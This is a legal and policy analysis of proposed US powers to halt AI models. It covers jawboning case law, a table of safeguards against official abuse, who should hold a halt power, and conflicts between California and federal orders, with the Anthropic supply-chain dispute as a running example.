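Without a statute, officials keep the powers they have already used. In an October 2026 critique, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, argued that the executive branch can already take a model off the market without publishing criteria, giving public reasons or offering a way to appeal. Cato warned that a president could use this freedom against a company whose model seemed "too woke" or appeared to spread misinformation.

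The critique also reports that Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic and is now vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". Jeffrey Kessler had hinted at the same thing in July. Neither official said the government would do this only in response to a defined danger.

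Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designations and won one of its two cases, so Cato goes slightly too far when it writes that a company has no way to turn to the courts. Cato is nearly right about export controls, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from ordinary judicial review, in which a judge asks whether an agency acted reasonably. A developer challenging an export-control order would have to argue that it violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute altogether. Under a halt statute with normal court review, the developer could also argue that the evidence was weak.

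### What the jawboning cases forbid

The Supreme Court has set some limits on informal pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It couldn't ban anything, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the titles. One distributor stopped selling them. The Court held that the commission's actions were unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor had formally chosen to stop.

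In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. She allegedly told one insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it cut ties with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies, but they may not threaten legal action to suppress views they dislike. To decide whether an official broke this rule, courts consider the official's words and powers, and whether the company reasonably felt threatened.

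These cases would help a developer if an official threatened export controls unless its model stopped criticising the president. They would help much less if the official made the same threat to get a model that writes malware withdrawn, because the threat would concern a danger rather than a viewpoint. The official might have both motives. Cato notes that the Federal Trade Commission also intends to treat ideological bias in AI models as a deceptive practice. A developer that gets a call from an official about a safety fault may therefore wonder whether changing the model's political answers would satisfy the official.

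Lawsuits over jawboning are also hard to win. A company that gives in usually doesn't want to sue, because it wants good relations with the government. Even after winning in the Supreme Court, the NRA could not make Vullo pay damages, because an appeals court held in 2025 that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### Whether a statute would replace informal pressure

Officials with a formal power might use it to make more effective threats, whereas the reply to the critics assumes they would use it instead of making threats. An official could call a developer and say that an order will follow on Friday unless the company changes something. If the company agrees, no order is issued, so nobody writes down reasons, reports to Congress or appears before a judge.

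This danger is greatest when a developer expects the courts to let a halt stand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official makes an improper demand that would cost a developer $60 million to satisfy, and threatens a halt that would cost it $100 million if the courts let it stand. Under export controls, whose use against models is legally doubtful, the developer puts the chance that the halt will stand at 50%. Refusing costs it $50 million on average, so it refuses. Under a broad new statute, it puts the chance at 90%, so refusing costs $90 million on average and it gives in. Under a statute limited to catastrophic danger, with evidence that a judge will examine, the chance might be 10%, so refusing would cost $10 million on average and the developer would refuse.

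A narrow statute could make developers harder to bully than they are now, provided a judge rules before most of the money is lost, but a badly drafted one could leave them more exposed. Officials would also keep their existing powers unless Congress closed them off, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do for catastrophic risks. Congress could also require officials to record every request to withdraw or change a model, including those the developer accepts, and send the record to a committee. Officials are less likely to make improper demands by telephone if they expect others to read about the call.

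### Which safeguard stops which abuse

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | How officials might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Inventing a justification afterwards | Giving vague or secret reasons |
| Least restrictive measure | Using a small fault to inflict a large loss | Claiming that nothing milder would work in time |
| Automatic expiry | Keeping a model offline as a bargaining chip | Renewing the order repeatedly |
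| Rapid court review | Acting unlawfully and relying on delay | Citing national security so that judges defer |
| Report to the legislature | Acting in secret | Relying on a friendly majority |
| Outside technical advice | Acting on a false or exaggerated claim | Choosing compliant advisers |
| Compensation | Using the cost of a halt as a punishment | Leaving taxpayers to pay |

A regulator needs to give its reasons with the order, since Michael's memorandum came too late to show why Trump and Hegseth had acted. The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, sent to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. Some details would have to stay classified, but the Council wants the criteria to be public so that companies can plan.

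A requirement to choose the least restrictive measure works only if someone enforces it. The statute in Lin's case already required the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures, but in March she found that the department had ignored this and other safeguards, according to the text reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials produce new evidence. The evidence requirement is essential because renewal can otherwise become routine. American law requires presidents to renew national emergencies every year, yet they have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

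Court review has to be both fast and thorough. Anthropic filed both of its lawsuits on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures before her within the month, but the court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges' interference in military supply during a war. It had agreed to hurry but did not decide the case until 25 September, 200 days after Anthropic filed it. A halt statute should therefore set a deadline for the judge and specify how much evidence the government must show.

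Outside technical advice might have prevented the Pentagon's central mistake, because an engineer who knew how the military runs Claude could have explained that Anthropic had no access to it. The Atlantic Council wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to make a written finding before the export-control bureau can restrict a model. This would improve the evidence, but both bodies belong to the Commerce Department, so a secretary who wanted to punish a company could pressure both. The Council adds that CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director, and warns that companies may stop sharing information with it if what they disclose can lead to an order.

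Compensation is the hardest of these safeguards to design. If a model earns $20 million a day, an unlawful 18-day halt costs its developer $360 million. An agency that had to pay that from its own budget might avoid issuing even justified orders. The government could instead pay from general public funds, and only when a court found that officials had no reasonable basis for acting. Developers would then get nothing for honest mistakes made in a hurry, which is hard on them but keeps the power usable. Hospitals and businesses that lost the service would probably get nothing either way.

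### Who should give the order

Both federal bills give the power to a cabinet secretary, who can act quickly, has access to intelligence and answers to an elected president. But the president can fire a secretary at any time, and the dispute with Anthropic began with a cabinet secretary and the president acting on the same day. The Kill Switch Act's requirement to consult other cabinet members offers little protection, because the president can fire them too.

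An independent agency, run by several commissioners with fixed terms, would be harder for a president to direct. It could also employ permanent technical staff. But several commissioners may take longer to agree, and companies may gain influence over an agency that deals with only one industry. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal, so an agency's independence may be weaker than its statute suggests.

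If an agency had to apply to a court for a halt, the official who wants it would not be the one who decides. Judges can act within hours, as in the 1971 pollution emergency in Birmingham, Alabama. But a judge acting that quickly would usually hear only the government's side, and few judges could assess for themselves whether a model was dangerous.

These options can be combined. American surveillance law lets the attorney general approve urgent wiretaps of suspected foreign agents, but requires an application to a special court within seven days. A halt statute could similarly let an official stop a model for 72 hours, after which the model would return to service unless a judge had extended the order. A malicious official acting alone could then inflict at most three days of losses. Officials would have only those three days to gather evidence, which favours giving the power to a body that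 already tests models.

A state could also hold the power, as California's report proposes. This would be a useful backup if the federal government refused to act, for instance because the military relied on the model. But governors, too, could act on grudges, and states have less access to intelligence. A state may also struggle to halt a model beyond its own borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. That law covered only sales inside California, however, and an order to cut off users in Texas would be much more open to challenge.

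### Conflicting state and federal orders

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Suppose California orders a developer to suspend a model, and the Pentagon then uses the Defense Production Act to demand continued supply. If the Pentagon's order is lawful, it would override California's for military use, but California could probably still stop the developer from offering the model to the public. Hegseth's threat to use the act against Anthropic suggests such a clash is possible.

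The law is less clear if a federal official has only lifted a federal halt while California's halt remains in force. The developer could obey both governments by keeping the model offline, so the orders don't directly conflict. A court would have to decide whether California was obstructing Congress's purpose. Congress can avoid this uncertainty by stating which state laws it preempts, or displaces.

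Congress has so far declined to override all state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). The ban would have made a state shutdown power unenforceable. Hung prefers a cooperative arrangement in which states can experiment. This suits rules on hiring software better than emergency orders, because a developer can follow different hiring rules in different states more easily than it can run one model under several conflicting orders.

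The rewritten FRONTIER Act would preempt only state laws less stringent than its own, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. That test is hard to apply to a power to halt. California would require "compelling evidence" and the least restrictive measure, both of which protect developers more than the original federal bill did. A developer could argue that California's law is therefore less stringent and so preempted. California would answer that its law adds a second authority able to stop a model. The bill should specify whether states may issue emergency orders, and whose order governs when a federal official has already examined the same danger.

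The White House wants a single national standard. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt many of them. The order couldn't displace state laws by itself. Trump has also promised to become "Mr. Veto" under a Democratic Congress, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). In September the Senate blocked even a Republican bill that would only have made developers install a shutdown mechanism. California may therefore have a working shutdown power before Congress creates a federal one, and a developer challenging the state's first shutdown order would probably raise free speech, due process and preemption claims.
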